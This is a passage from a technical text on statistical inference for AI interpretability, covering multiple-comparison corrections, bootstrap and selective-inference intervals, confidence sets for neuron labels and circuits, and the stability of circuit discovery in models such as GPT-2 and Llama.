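The reference distribution is the easiest of these choices to overlook, because software often sets it by default. Merrick and Taly computed attributions for a high-income borrower whose predicted default risk, 0.28, was high enough for a rejection. With all applicants as the reference, the borrower's credit score, income and debt ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. With only accepted applicants as the reference, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. All the 95% intervals had half-widths below 0.001, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. A rejected borrower probably wants the comparison with accepted applicants, and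 the analyst has to choose the reference before computing any interval.

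## Thousands of effects at once

A circuit search estimates the effects of tens of thousands of connections from the same inputs. If each connection gets its own 95% interval, about one interval in twenty will miss the true effect, and nobody can tell which. Even with 100 independent intervals, the probability that all of them contain the true effect is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

### Correlations in a network with random weights

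*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that an analysis without correction for multiple comparisons can find statistically significant correlations with sentiment in an untrained network. The network was BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights. The analysis took 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each sentence. It then reduced each layer to its principal components, the directions in which these averages vary most, and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Several combinations of layer and component had a p-value below 0.05.

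With 300 sentences, any correlation stronger than about 0.11 passes that threshold. If all the true correlations were zero, about 5% of the combinations would pass by chance. The paper deliberately omits a correction for the number of tests and says these weak correlations are not expected to survive one. For a hypothetical 100 combinations, the simplest correction would raise the threshold to about 0.20. Some of the correlations may also be real, because random layers still pass on information about the words, and the correction doesn't address this.

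### Which errors to limit

Researchers can ask for three different guarantees when they report many effects:

| Criterion | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous coverage | The probability that all the intervals contain their parameters | Can I rely on every interval, whichever one I look at? |
| False discovery rate | The expected share of connections with no effect among those reported as having one | How much of this list of connections is spurious? |
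| False coverage rate | The expected share of intervals that miss, among those reported | How many of the intervals on this list are wrong? |

(Both rates count an empty list as having no errors.)

The false discovery rate suits a long list of candidates for further study. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) considers a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few of its 32,000 learned features. Suppose 500 of these features are related to sentiment and a test at the 5% level detects them all. It also picks up about 1,575 of the other 31,500, so about three quarters of the discoveries are false.

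The usual remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values in ascending order, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and reports the features with the k smallest p-values. For independent tests, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%. The paper uses knockoffs instead. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same statistical relation to the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. The number of copies that look important indicates how many real features look important by chance.

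A low false discovery rate doesn't show how large any effect is. In 2005, Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed the false coverage rate for intervals that estimate the sizes of selected effects. If a researcher reports R of m connections, the method computes each interval at level 1 − 0.05R/m instead of 0.95. For 500 connections out of about 32,000, the normal multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.36. The guarantee is an average over the list, so 25 of the 500 intervals can be wrong, including the one for the connection that interests a reader most. The intervals need simultaneous coverage to protect a reader who picks one from the list.

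### The price of simultaneous coverage

The number of connections depends on how researchers draw the network as a graph. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 in GPT-2 small. Most of them, 28,512, run between attention heads, because each head has three inputs (queries, keys and values) and every head in the earlier layers connects to all three. Another 3,744 link heads with MLP modules or the token embeddings, 78 link these modules and embeddings with one another, and 157 lead to the output.

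The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of any miss equally among the intervals. The probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual miss probabilities, so the correction works whether or not the estimates are independent. For 32,491 connections, the normal multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.81. An interval's width is proportional to the multiplier and to 1/√n, so keeping the original width takes (4.81/1.96)², or about six, times as many inputs.

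Much larger families of effects require only slightly wider intervals. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts a connection separately at each token position, which gives about 590,000 connections in GPT-2 small on one task and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) doesn't separate connections by position and counts 3.88 million in the version of CodeLlama with 13 billion weights.

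| Family of connections | Number | Bonferroni multiplier | Inputs for the original width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single connection | 1 | 1.96 | 1× |
| GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 4.81 | 6.0× |
| GPT-2 small, by token position | 590,000 | 5.36 | 7.5× |
| CodeLlama-13B | 3.88 million | 5.69 | 8.4× |
| Llama-3-8B, by token position | 25.7 million | 6.00 | 9.4× |

These multipliers rely on the normal approximation far out in its tails. Each GPT-2 interval should miss on either side with a probability of only about one in 1.3 million, compared with one in 40 for an ordinary 95% interval, and a small error in the approximation matters much more at the smaller probability. If the scores have a skewness of 2 and there are 1,000 pairs of prompts, the ordinary interval misses on its worse side about 1.2 times as often as it should, while the Bonferroni interval misses there roughly ten times as often as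 it should.

Scores with known limits avoid this problem. *Statistical Inference for Probability Barycenters and Kolmogorov Moments* (2026) combines Hoeffding's inequality with the same division of the error, which for m connections gives intervals with half-width

(b − a) × √(ln(2m/α)/(2n)).

With scores between −1 and 1 and 1,000 pairs, the half-width is 0.168, compared with 0.086 for a single connection. All 32,491 intervals then hold at once with a probability of at least 95% in a finite sample. Getting back to the single-connection width would take just under four times as many inputs. That is a smaller relative increase than for the normal interval, but only because Hoeffding's interval was so wide to begin with.

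### The multiplier bootstrap

Bonferroni allows for the worst possible dependence between estimates. The scores of different connections often rise and fall together, for example when several heads read the same token, and an analyst can use this to narrow the intervals. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012), in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums*, developed the standard method. In a version that allows for each connection's own variability, it works as follows:

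1. Score every connection on the same n pairs of prompts, and compute each connection's average and standard deviation.
2. Subtract the connection's average from each score and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Draw n random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each pair of prompts.
4. For each connection, multiply the standardised scores by these numbers, add up the products and divide by √n. Record the largest absolute result among all the connections.
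5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times, and let q be the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima.
6. Give each connection the interval from q standard errors below its average to q standard errors above it.

Each draw in step 4 simulates the errors that another sample of prompts would produce in all the averages. Each pair gets one random number, which is used for all the connections, so errors that tend to occur together in the data also occur together in the draws. The value q estimates how large the largest standardised error is likely to be. If that error is smaller than q, every interval contains its parameter. Computing the draws and q requires no further runs of the network.

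Correlation lowers q because two connections whose errors always coincide give one chance of a miss instead of two. If the errors were independent, q would be 4.80, and Bonferroni would require almost no extra inputs. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, q would be about 4.4. With a correlation of 0.9, q would be about 3.2, which would require less than half the inputs that Bonferroni needs.

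Without the division in step 2, all the intervals would have the same width, as *Robust Max Statistics for High-Dimensional Inference* (2024) points out, and a few very noisy connections would widen the intervals for thousands of steady ones. The paper recommends dividing by the standard deviation raised to a power between 0 and 1, because full standardisation removes differences in scale that make the maximum easier to approximate.

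There can be far more connections than inputs. For bounded scores, Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the coverage tends to the stated level if (ln p)⁷/n tends to zero, where p is the number of parameters, whatever the correlations. In *Notes on the dimension dependence in high-dimensional central limit theorems for hyperrectangles*, Koike (2019) reduced the exponent to 5, and to 3 if all the components share a common factor. Under stronger assumptions, *High-Dimensional Gaussian and Bootstrap Approximation* (2026) obtains an error that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.

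These asymptotic guarantees are of little help at the sample sizes people use. For 32,491 connections, (ln p)⁷ is about 13 million and (ln p)⁵ about 121,000. With the unspecified constants set to one, the 2026 bound on the bootstrap's error for 1,000 pairs is more than 7, although an error in a probability cannot exceed 1. The method may work well at that size, but showing that it does requires simulations on scores like the ones being analyzed.

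The method is known to work less well when scores are skewed, because normal random numbers are symmetric and do not reproduce the skewness. *High Dimensional Bootstrap and Asymptotic Expansion for the k-th Largest Coordinate* (2026) proves that using multipliers with a suitable third moment instead removes the largest part of the resulting coverage error. An analyst only has to change the distribution in step 3.

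Rare effects are a worse problem. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses multiplier intervals to compare the features of sparse autoencoders. It proves that the multiplier bootstrap fails in the same way as the ordinary one if a sample contains none of the rare relevant documents, and it flags such results as invalid. A large family of effects makes this failure almost certain. Suppose 325 of the connections, one in a hundred, each matter on only one prompt in a thousand. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, each has a 37% chance of showing no effect, so about 120 intervals shrink to the single point 0. The true simultaneous coverage is then practically zero, unless all these connections depend on the same rare prompts. Hoeffding's intervals are wide enough to allow for such effects.

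### What exact patching costs

The ordinary run and the run on the corrupted prompt, which supplies the patched values, are the same for all connections, so a researcher needs to do each only once per pair of prompts. Scoring each connection then takes one more run per pair. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) count runs this way. Scoring all 32,491 connections on 1,000 pairs takes about 32.5 million runs. Repeating the ordinary run for every connection would raise the total to about 65 million.

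Keeping each interval as narrow as a single 95% interval under a Bonferroni correction would multiply the 32.5 million runs by six, to about 195 million. For Llama-3-8B, with connections counted by token position, even 1,000 pairs would take 25.7 billion runs. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports 154,345 patches in 10.3 hours on one graphics processor, or about four a second. At that speed, 32.5 million runs would take three months. This estimate is rough because that study used a different kind of patch and a model as small as GPT-2 should run faster.

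Edge attribution patching needs only a few runs per pair to estimate the effects of all the connections, because one gradient calculation covers them all. Its estimates are biased, so it cannot replace exact patching, but it can help to decide which connections to patch.

### A direction with 768 coordinates

Some explanation parameters are vectors. For instance, a probe may represent a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, and in GPT-2 small that direction has 768 coordinates. A simple estimate of the direction is the difference between the activations on a prompt and on its corrupted partner, averaged over n pairs.

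The standard confidence set for a mean vector v with estimate v̂ is the ellipsoid of all v that satisfy

n (v̂ − v)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (v̂ − v) ≤ χ²,

where Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix of the differences and χ² is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 768 degrees of freedom, about 834. The set extends √834, or 28.9, standard errors from the estimate along each of its axes.

A radius of 28.9 is much larger than 1.96 but only slightly larger than the typical length of the error vector. If the coordinates have independent errors of one standard error each, that length is about √768, or 27.7. With 1,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, the radius is 0.91. If the estimated vector is 2 units long, the true direction could then differ from the estimated direction by up to 27 degrees.

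The formula also needs the inverse of Σ̂. With 768 pairs or fewer, Σ̂ has no inverse because the sample shows no variation in some directions. Maleki and colleagues describe how methods that invert matrices became unstable or ill-posed when data sets had very many features. Error in Σ̂ remains a problem well above 768 pairs. For normally distributed differences, an exact version of the ellipsoid accounts for this error. Its radius is about 63 standard errors with 1,000 pairs and 30 with 10,000.

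An analyst can avoid the inverse by bootstrapping the distance between the estimate and the truth and using its 95th percentile as the radius of a ball. In simulations with 300 observations, *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) found that bootstrap sets for a high-dimensional mean had close to the stated coverage, or slightly more. An analyst interested in separate coordinates can use a Bonferroni box, which extends only 4.0 standard errors in each. The box is a poor choice for questions about the whole direction, because the errors it allows in all the coordinates can add up.

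When a probe is trained as a classifier on fewer inputs than dimensions, many different directions usually separate the training examples perfectly. Penalising large weights selects one of them, but the penalty then becomes part of the definition of the parameter.

### Reporting only the largest effects

Circuit methods typically report only the strongest connections. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which sorts all the connections by absolute score and keeps the top k. An estimate can reach the top because the effect is large or because the error is large, so the selected estimates are, on average, too large in absolute value. If none of the 32,491 connections had any effect and their errors were independent, the largest estimate would be about 4.3 standard errors from zero, and its ordinary 95% interval would almost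 certainly miss the true value.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated ordinary 90% intervals for the largest of several estimates. The intervals contained the true value in 0.9% of data sets with no signal, 78% with a medium signal and 89% with a strong one. With a strong signal, the candidate with the largest true value nearly always has the largest estimate, so the selection adds little error.

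Simultaneous intervals are one solution. If all of them are right, so are the selected ones, even if the researcher chose them by browsing the results. Neufeld and colleagues object that this protection is uneven. In another simulation, one candidate had a true mean of four standard errors and the others had true means of zero. The Bonferroni 90% interval for the winner was right in 98% of all data sets, but in only 81% of those where a wrong candidate had won. They argue for conditional coverage, which has to reach the stated level separately for each possible selection. That seems the better standard for someone planning to build on one connection, although they acknowledge that it can leave almost no statistical power.

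Sample splitting provides conditional coverage with ordinary formulas. A researcher selects connections using half of the pairs and computes the intervals from the other half, whose errors did not influence the selection. Halving the data makes each interval √2 times as wide, so the half-width for one selected connection is 2.77 full-sample standard errors, compared with 4.81 for Bonferroni. If the intervals for all the selected connections must hold at once, this advantage disappears at a little over 70 connections. If the prompts come from templates, no template must appear in both halves.

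Selective inference uses the same data to select a connection and to estimate its effect, and corrects for the reuse. Suppose the connection with the largest estimate is selected, and the estimates are independent and normal with known variances. Given which connection was selected and the runner-up's estimate l, the selected connection's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below l. If the largest estimate is 5 standard errors and the runner-up's is 3, the 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 7.0, close to the ordinary one. If the runner-up's is 4.9, the interval runs from about −32 to 6. The expected width of these intervals is infinite. The method also needs an exact description of the selection rule, so it can't be used for connections chosen by eye.

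*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes simultaneous intervals that concentrate on the likely winners. When testing a candidate set of true effects, the method allows large errors in connections that are far behind in that set, because they would rarely win. Nearly all of the 5% error rate can then go to the close competitors. The values that pass the test form the winner's interval. This interval approaches the ordinary one when one connection is far ahead, and it is never wider than the fully simultaneous one. The method works for any dependence between the estimates and extends to the top k connections. At the boundary of a circuit, however, hundreds of connections may have nearly equal effects, and the intervals there would be only slightly narrower than fully simultaneous ones.

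| Approach | Selection rules it allows | Coverage | Half-width for one winner, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 32,491 connections | Any | Simultaneous | 4.81 |
| Sample splitting, two halves | Any, on the first half | Conditional on the selection | 2.77 |
| Selective inference | Only an exactly stated rule | Conditional on the selection | About 2 for a clear winner, unlimited for a close one |
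| Zrnic and Fithian | The largest, or the top k | Average over selections | Between 1.96 and 4.81 |

Most of this literature addresses experiments where observations are scarce. With a network, new prompts are often easy to obtain and the patched runs take a lot of compute, which favours splitting. A researcher can screen all the connections with the gradient approximation on one set of prompts, then patch only the top 500 exactly on new ones. Simultaneous 95% intervals for 500 connections need a multiplier of 3.89. With 4,000 new pairs, they are as narrow as an ordinary interval with 1,000, and they require 2 million patched runs instead of 195 million. The approximation's bias does not affect these intervals because it only influenced which connections were chosen. It may have excluded important connections, though, and the intervals contain no information about those.

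### Intervals for ranks

People often read an explanation as a ranking and ignore the scores. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) fitted a model to bicycle rental data and ranked its features by their average absolute Shapley value over 50 records. One ordering appeared in 69% of samples of that size, and another, which swapped two features, appeared in 29%.

Their method computes a confidence interval for each feature's true rank, the rank it would have with unlimited records. For every pair of features, it runs two one-sided paired t-tests, one for each direction. Holm's procedure, a refinement of Bonferroni, or a bootstrap alternative then adjusts the p-values so that the probability of even one false comparison is at most α. With rank 1 for the least important of p features, the interval for a feature runs from

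1 + (the number of features it significantly exceeds) to p − (the number that significantly exceed it).

If feature A significantly exceeds B and C, but the test cannot separate B from C, A has rank 3, the highest, and both B and C have the interval from 1 to 2. If all the comparisons are correct, every interval contains its feature's true rank, which gives simultaneous coverage. To find the top k features, an analyst keeps every feature whose interval includes any of the top k ranks. This list contains all the true top k with probability at least 1 − α, but it may have many more than k features.

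In simulations with up to 50 features, coverage was almost 100% instead of the intended 90%, so the intervals were wider than necessary. Intervals made from percentiles of the ranks in bootstrap samples, by contrast, failed to cover the true ranks. The guarantee depends on the t-tests, and Neuhof and Benjamini found that coverage can fail if the importance values have an extremely long tail. On a data set with 118 features, 31 had an importance of exactly zero, and each had a rank interval from 1 to 31.

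This method could be applied to patching scores, because each pair of prompts gives one score per connection. But comparing 32,491 connections would require more than a billion one-sided tests, and the first step of Holm's procedure would use a multiplier of about 6.5. The thousands of connections with effects near zero would also have very wide intervals. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest filtering out unimportant features first, which an analyst should do on separate data.

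### Finding the top k with fewer runs

Identifying the top k features doesn't require precise estimates for every feature. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender who must tell a rejected applicant the four main reasons for the decision. The method returns k features and aims to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each has a Shapley value no more than ε below the true kth largest.

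The obvious approach computes Bonferroni intervals for all features and samples until every interval is narrower than ε. SHAP@k instead divides the features into the current top k and the rest, and stops when the highest upper limit among the rest exceeds the lowest lower limit in the top k by no more than ε. Until then, it takes new samples only for the two features that set these limits, so a feature clearly in the top k can keep a wide interval.

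Kariyappa and colleagues explained rejections by small neural networks on four credit data sets, with k = 4, ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The average number of model runs per explanation fell by a factor of between 3 and 14:

| Data set | Features | Runs until all intervals are narrow | Runs with SHAP@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 397,607 | 27,982 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 10,501 | 3,184 |
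| HELOC | 23 | 95,641 | 9,221 |
| UCI Credit | 15 | 53,460 | 14,485 |

A variant for KernelSHAP saved a factor of 1.2 to 8. It can use only the new stopping rule, because KernelSHAP estimates all the features together.

The procedure does save runs, but its guarantee is weaker than stated. The intervals use the normal approximation at an error probability of one in a million, where it is least reliable. The procedure also checks the intervals after every new sample, while the multiplier accounts for only one check. Confidence sequences would fix both problems for bounded scores but would require more runs.

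The same idea could reduce the number of runs that exact patching needs, because a researcher can patch each connection separately. Most connections are probably far from the threshold for entering a circuit, so a few runs would be enough to decide whether each one belongs. The remaining runs could then go to the borderline connections.

### When the selection changes the parameter

All the methods above assume that each connection's effect has a definite value whether or not anyone selects it. Patching effects meet this assumption because the network's graph of connections is known. The assumption fails if a researcher first infers a causal graph from recorded data, for example to show which of several concepts influences another, and then estimates an effect within that graph. The formula for the effect, and therefore the parameter being estimated, can depend on which graph the researcher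 infers.

Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, studies this case for linear models with normally distributed noise. If one link in the true graph is weak, the selected graph may be wrong, and an interval that assumes it is correct then covers the true effect too rarely. A simple remedy is to compute an ordinary 95% interval under every candidate graph and report the union of these intervals. The union has at least 95% coverage in finite samples if the true graph is among the candidates. As with inverted tests, it needs no correction for the number of candidates.

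The union may consist of separate pieces. Suppose one graph gives an effect of 0.10 and another gives 0.50, each with a margin of 0.02 (invented figures). The confidence set is then 0.08 to 0.12 together with 0.48 to 0.52. A single interval would have to run from 0.08 to 0.52. More data shrinks the pieces, but the gap between them remains if the data cannot distinguish the two graphs. Zhao proves that in such cases any valid interval can be longer than the interval for a known graph by a factor that grows like √n. For other weak links, the candidate graphs give nearly the same effect, and the extra length stays bounded.

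## Sets of candidate labels and circuits

A neuron label or a circuit is chosen from a list of candidates, so its confidence set is a shortlist rather than an interval. The shortlist contains the right candidate at a stated rate over repeated samples. It has one entry if the data clearly favour one candidate, and may have hundreds if they don't.

### Keeping every near-best candidate

Each candidate c has a true error R(c), its average error over all inputs of the relevant kind. The researcher estimates R(c) by R̂(c), the average error on a sample. The right explanation is the candidate with the lowest true error, and several may tie. Suppose that, with probability at least 95%, all the estimates are simultaneously within r of their true values. The confidence set then consists of every candidate whose estimated error is within 2r of the lowest estimate.

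To see why this works, let c* be a candidate with the lowest true error and ĉ the candidate with the lowest estimate. If all the estimates are within r of the truth, then

R̂(c*) ≤ R(c*) + r ≤ R(ĉ) + r ≤ R̂(ĉ) + 2r.

The first and last steps use the limit on the estimation errors, and the middle step holds because no candidate has a lower true error than c*. So the set contains c* and, by the same argument, every candidate that ties with it. The true error of any member exceeds the lowest true error by at most 4r.

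For errors between 0 and 1, r can be the half-width of a Hoeffding interval with a Bonferroni correction, √(ln(2m/α)/(2n)) for m candidates and n inputs. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and α = 0.05, r is 0.023, so the set keeps every candidate whose estimated error is within 0.046 of the lowest. If some estimates are more precise than others, each candidate can have its own margin. The set then keeps a candidate unless the lower limit for its error is above another candidate's upper limit.

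### Labels for neurons in image models

To label a neuron, a researcher shows the network a set of probing images and looks for the concept that best matches the neuron's activity. The label can depend on the number of images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a neuron whose label was "merchandising" or "slogan" with small probing sets and "signage" with larger ones.

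They treat labelling, which means finding a human concept that matches part of a network, as roughly the inverse of training a network to match a human concept. This lets them adapt a standard result from learning theory. If the list of concepts is finite and the images are independent draws, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured similarity to the neuron is within r of its true similarity. In that case, the label with the highest measured similarity has a true similarity at most 2r below that of the best label. The shortlist follows from this result alone, with the signs reversed because a high similarity is good.

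The size of r depends on the similarity measure, because some measures use only a few of the images. The table uses the formulas of Yan and colleagues for 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and a neuron that is active on 5% of the images. The ordinary concept appears in 5% of the images and the rare one in 0.1%.

| Measure | Definition | r, ordinary concept | r, rare concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of images on which neuron and concept agree | 0.023 | 0.023 |
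| Precision | Share of activating images that show the concept | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Images with both, divided by images with at least one | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Recall | Share of images with the concept that activate the neuron | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | Probability that an image with the concept activates the neuron more than one without it | 0.11 | 0.73 |

For the rare concept, recall and AUROC depend on about ten images. In simulations with 1,000 random probing sets, their errors for a concept this rare were indeed much larger than those of precision and IoU. Accuracy had the smallest errors for both concepts. For the ordinary concept, AUROC had smaller errors than precision, recall and IoU. The formulas don't predict this, so they are only a rough guide to the actual errors.

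A small r doesn't make accuracy the best choice, though. In the simulated example of an ordinary concept, the neuron is active and the concept is present in 3% of the images, and the right label has an accuracy of 96%. But a label for something that appears in none of the images agrees with the neuron whenever the neuron is inactive, so its accuracy is 95%. The difference of 0.01 is well inside the margin of 0.046, so the shortlist would usually include this label too. Guaranteeing its exclusion whenever the bound holds would take about 850,000 images.

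The right label has an IoU of 0.43 and the empty label has an IoU of 0, so 10,000 images are enough to exclude the empty label even though r is about four times as large. For the rare concept, even the right label has an IoU of only 0.018, so 10,000 images are not enough with this measure either.

Comparing labels on the same images shortens the list further, because only the images on which two labels disagree affect the comparison. A researcher can drop a label if another label is significantly better in a paired one-sided test, with the permitted 5% error divided among the 999 comparisons. The best label is dropped only if one of its own 999 tests is wrong, so the researcher doesn't need to correct for all possible pairs. In the accuracy example, this procedure would exclude the empty label 95% of the time with about 15,000 images. The guarantee is only asymptotic, because the tests rely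 on the normal approximation.

### Labels that win in resampled data

Yan and colleagues also propose using the bootstrap to build a set of candidate labels. They find the best label in each of 100 bootstrap samples of the probing images, then add labels to the set, starting with the one that was best most often, until the set includes the best label from at least 95 of the 100 samples.

The method works with any labelling procedure and can require little extra computation, because the network has to process each image only once. With the CLIP-Dissect procedure and about 1,200 candidate concepts, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time. The sets of candidate labels were usually small. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the sets needed to cover 90% of the runs contained an average of 3.1 labels with CLIP-Dissect and 2.1 with NetDissect, another labelling procedure. For ConvNeXt,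 another classifier, the averages were 5.6 and 7.0.

Their theorem about how often such a set contains the right label assumes that the right label is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds every other label's by at least a known gap Δ. Let p be an upper bound on the probability that the procedure picks a wrong label from one new probing set. For accuracy, the uniform bound gives

p = 2m·exp(−nΔ²/2).

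With 1,000 labels and 10,000 images, p is about 0.0075 if Δ is 0.05. If Δ is 0.02, the formula gives 271, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

The next step, calculating coverage, contains an error. In the December 2025 version, the main text and the appendix give different formulas, with p and 1 − p swapped. With p = 0.0075 and a set that accounts for 95 of 100 runs, the main text's formula gives a coverage of at least 99.9%, while the appendix's gives practically zero. The main text's formula can't be right in general either, because it gives zero coverage when all 100 runs produce the same label.

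A correct count is simple if the runs are independent. A set that covers at least t of the K runs can miss the right label only if at least t runs picked a wrong one. The coverage is therefore at least

Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to t − 1,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from K. For t = 95, K = 100 and p = 0.0075, the probability of missing the right label would be less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰. Nobody can be that certain of anything on the evidence of 10,000 images.

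The absurd result comes from treating the runs as independent repetitions of the study, although they all reuse the same images. If a wrong label by chance scores well above the others on the original images, it will also score highest in nearly all the resamples. Adding resamples gives a more precise description of this one data set but no more information about the population.

A valid bound has to treat the two sources of error separately. Suppose first that every similarity measured on the original images is within Δ/4 of its true value. The right label then leads by at least Δ/2 in those images. A resample can pick a wrong label only if resampling moves some label's similarity by more than another Δ/4, and given the original images, the resamples really are independent. The probability that the set misses the right label is then at most

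2m·exp(−nΔ²/8)

plus a term for the resampling, which is negligible when the first term is small. This bound is 0.0075 for a gap of 0.10, twice the gap that the original argument needs. For a gap of 0.05, it is useless.

In practice nobody knows the gap Δ, and for near-synonyms such as "sign" and "signage" it may be almost zero. The set of near-best labels has a guarantee that requires no assumption about the gap, and it keeps both labels if they tie. The bootstrap set is a useful description of stability, but Yan and colleagues did not measure how often it contains a known right answer. The output neurons of an image classifier would allow such a test, because each has a known class.

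### Too many circuits to list

In principle, a shortlist of circuits can be built the same way. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections and therefore 2^32491 subgraphs, counting those that don't connect the input to the output. A circuit's error can be defined as the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. Estimating this error to within 0.05 for all the subgraphs at once takes about 4.5 million inputs. If only circuits with exactly 500 connections are candidates, about 517,000 inputs are enough.

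These samples are large but feasible, because r depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the set can't be computed, since the number of subgraphs has 9,781 digits. The set would also be enormous. Adding a connection that does nothing leaves the error unchanged, so if 1,000 connections are irrelevant to the task, the set contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions of every near-best circuit that excludes them.

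A researcher can instead use one set of prompts to choose a short list of circuits, for example the results of 20 search methods, and compare them on new prompts. With 5,000 new prompts, r is 0.026 and the confidence set keeps every circuit within 0.052 of the best. The guarantee covers only the best of these 20 circuits, and there may be a much better one that no method found.

The calculation also needs an error with known bounds, which rules out faithfulness, the most common measure of a circuit's quality. Faithfulness is usually the effect of an input change in the circuit divided by its effect in the full network. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined how far this ratio was from its ideal value of 1. For one prompt, the distance was 0.27 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 in a larger circuit. Such extreme values typically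 came from prompts where the denominator, the effect in the full network, was close to zero. If the output measure is bounded, the difference between the two effects is a safer basis for a confidence set.

### How much circuits change between samples

Circuit searches usually avoid enumeration by scoring each connection separately. Méloux and colleagues measured how stable the results are. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about one billion weights, one tuned to follow instructions. The three tasks were Greater-Than, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, and making a verb agree with its subject.

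The main comparison used EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and the original input. The whole search was rerun on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, on newly generated data sets and on paraphrased prompts. The similarity of two circuits was measured by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the network's.

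| What varied | Mean overlap, as reported | Mean circuit error, as reported | Mean overlap, five shared combinations | Mean circuit error, five shared combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New data sets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The reported averages are not quite comparable, because the paraphrasing experiment left out verb agreement, where the circuits for both Llama models had errors of 0.73 or more. The last two columns use only the five combinations of model and task with results in all three rows.

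An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Individual results differ widely from the averages. Under the bootstrap, the overlap was 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, while GPT-2 small had the same circuit for verb agreement in every sample.

The bootstrap gave much less overlap than new data sets did, even though it is supposed to imitate the variation between new samples of the same size. The standard Llama model's circuit error on the indirect-object task also differed, at 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new data sets. The original and new prompts must therefore have differed in size or content. The figure of 0.561 shows that circuit searches can be fragile, but it does not reliably estimate how much a circuit would change with another sample of newly generated prompts.

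The choice of settings mattered at least as much. For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search and compared the resulting circuits with the most typical of the seven, which had 28 connections. A version that used the median score instead of the sum found a circuit of ten connections, only three of which were among the 28. The overlap was 0.086, though the difference in size meant it could have been at most 0.36. The two circuits had almost the same error, at 0.20 and 0.19.

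Searches that varied many settings at once produced 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. All 330 left out the same 32,027 of the model's 32,491 connections. The other 464 each appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 70% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the overlap between at least 100 bootstrap circuits, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8. Only one of their own eight bootstrap results meets this threshold, the one for GPT-2 small on verb agreement. The threshold is much stricter for small circuits. Two circuits with 100 connections each can differ in 11 of them and still have an overlap of 0.8. Some of the Llama circuits had six connections, and two circuits of that size that differ in one connection have an overlap of 0.71.

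### Why precise scores can give unstable circuits

A few hundred prompts give a fairly precise average of a typical connection's exact score in GPT-2 small. The circuit can still change a lot, because the search keeps or drops each connection by comparing its average with a cutoff, and a small error can reverse that decision when the average is close to the cutoff.

The number of reversals depends on how many connections are close to the cutoff. Let g be the number of connections per unit of effect size near the cutoff, and σ the standard error of each estimate. If the errors are normal and g is constant over the relevant range, the expected number of connections that appear in one sample's circuit but not in another's is

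2gσ/√π, or about 1.13gσ.

Suppose a circuit consists of the roughly 100 connections with effects above a cutoff of 0.01. If another 20 connections have effects between 0.009 and 0.01, and a similar number have effects between 0.01 and 0.011, g is about 20,000. If σ is 0.001, two samples will disagree on about 23 connections, and the overlap will be 0.80. Using 100 times as many prompts reduces σ to 0.0001 and raises the overlap to 0.98.

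Pruning can make the instability worse. After choosing the connections with the highest scores, many searches remove any connection that no longer has a path from the input or to the output. Losing one borderline connection can therefore remove several others.

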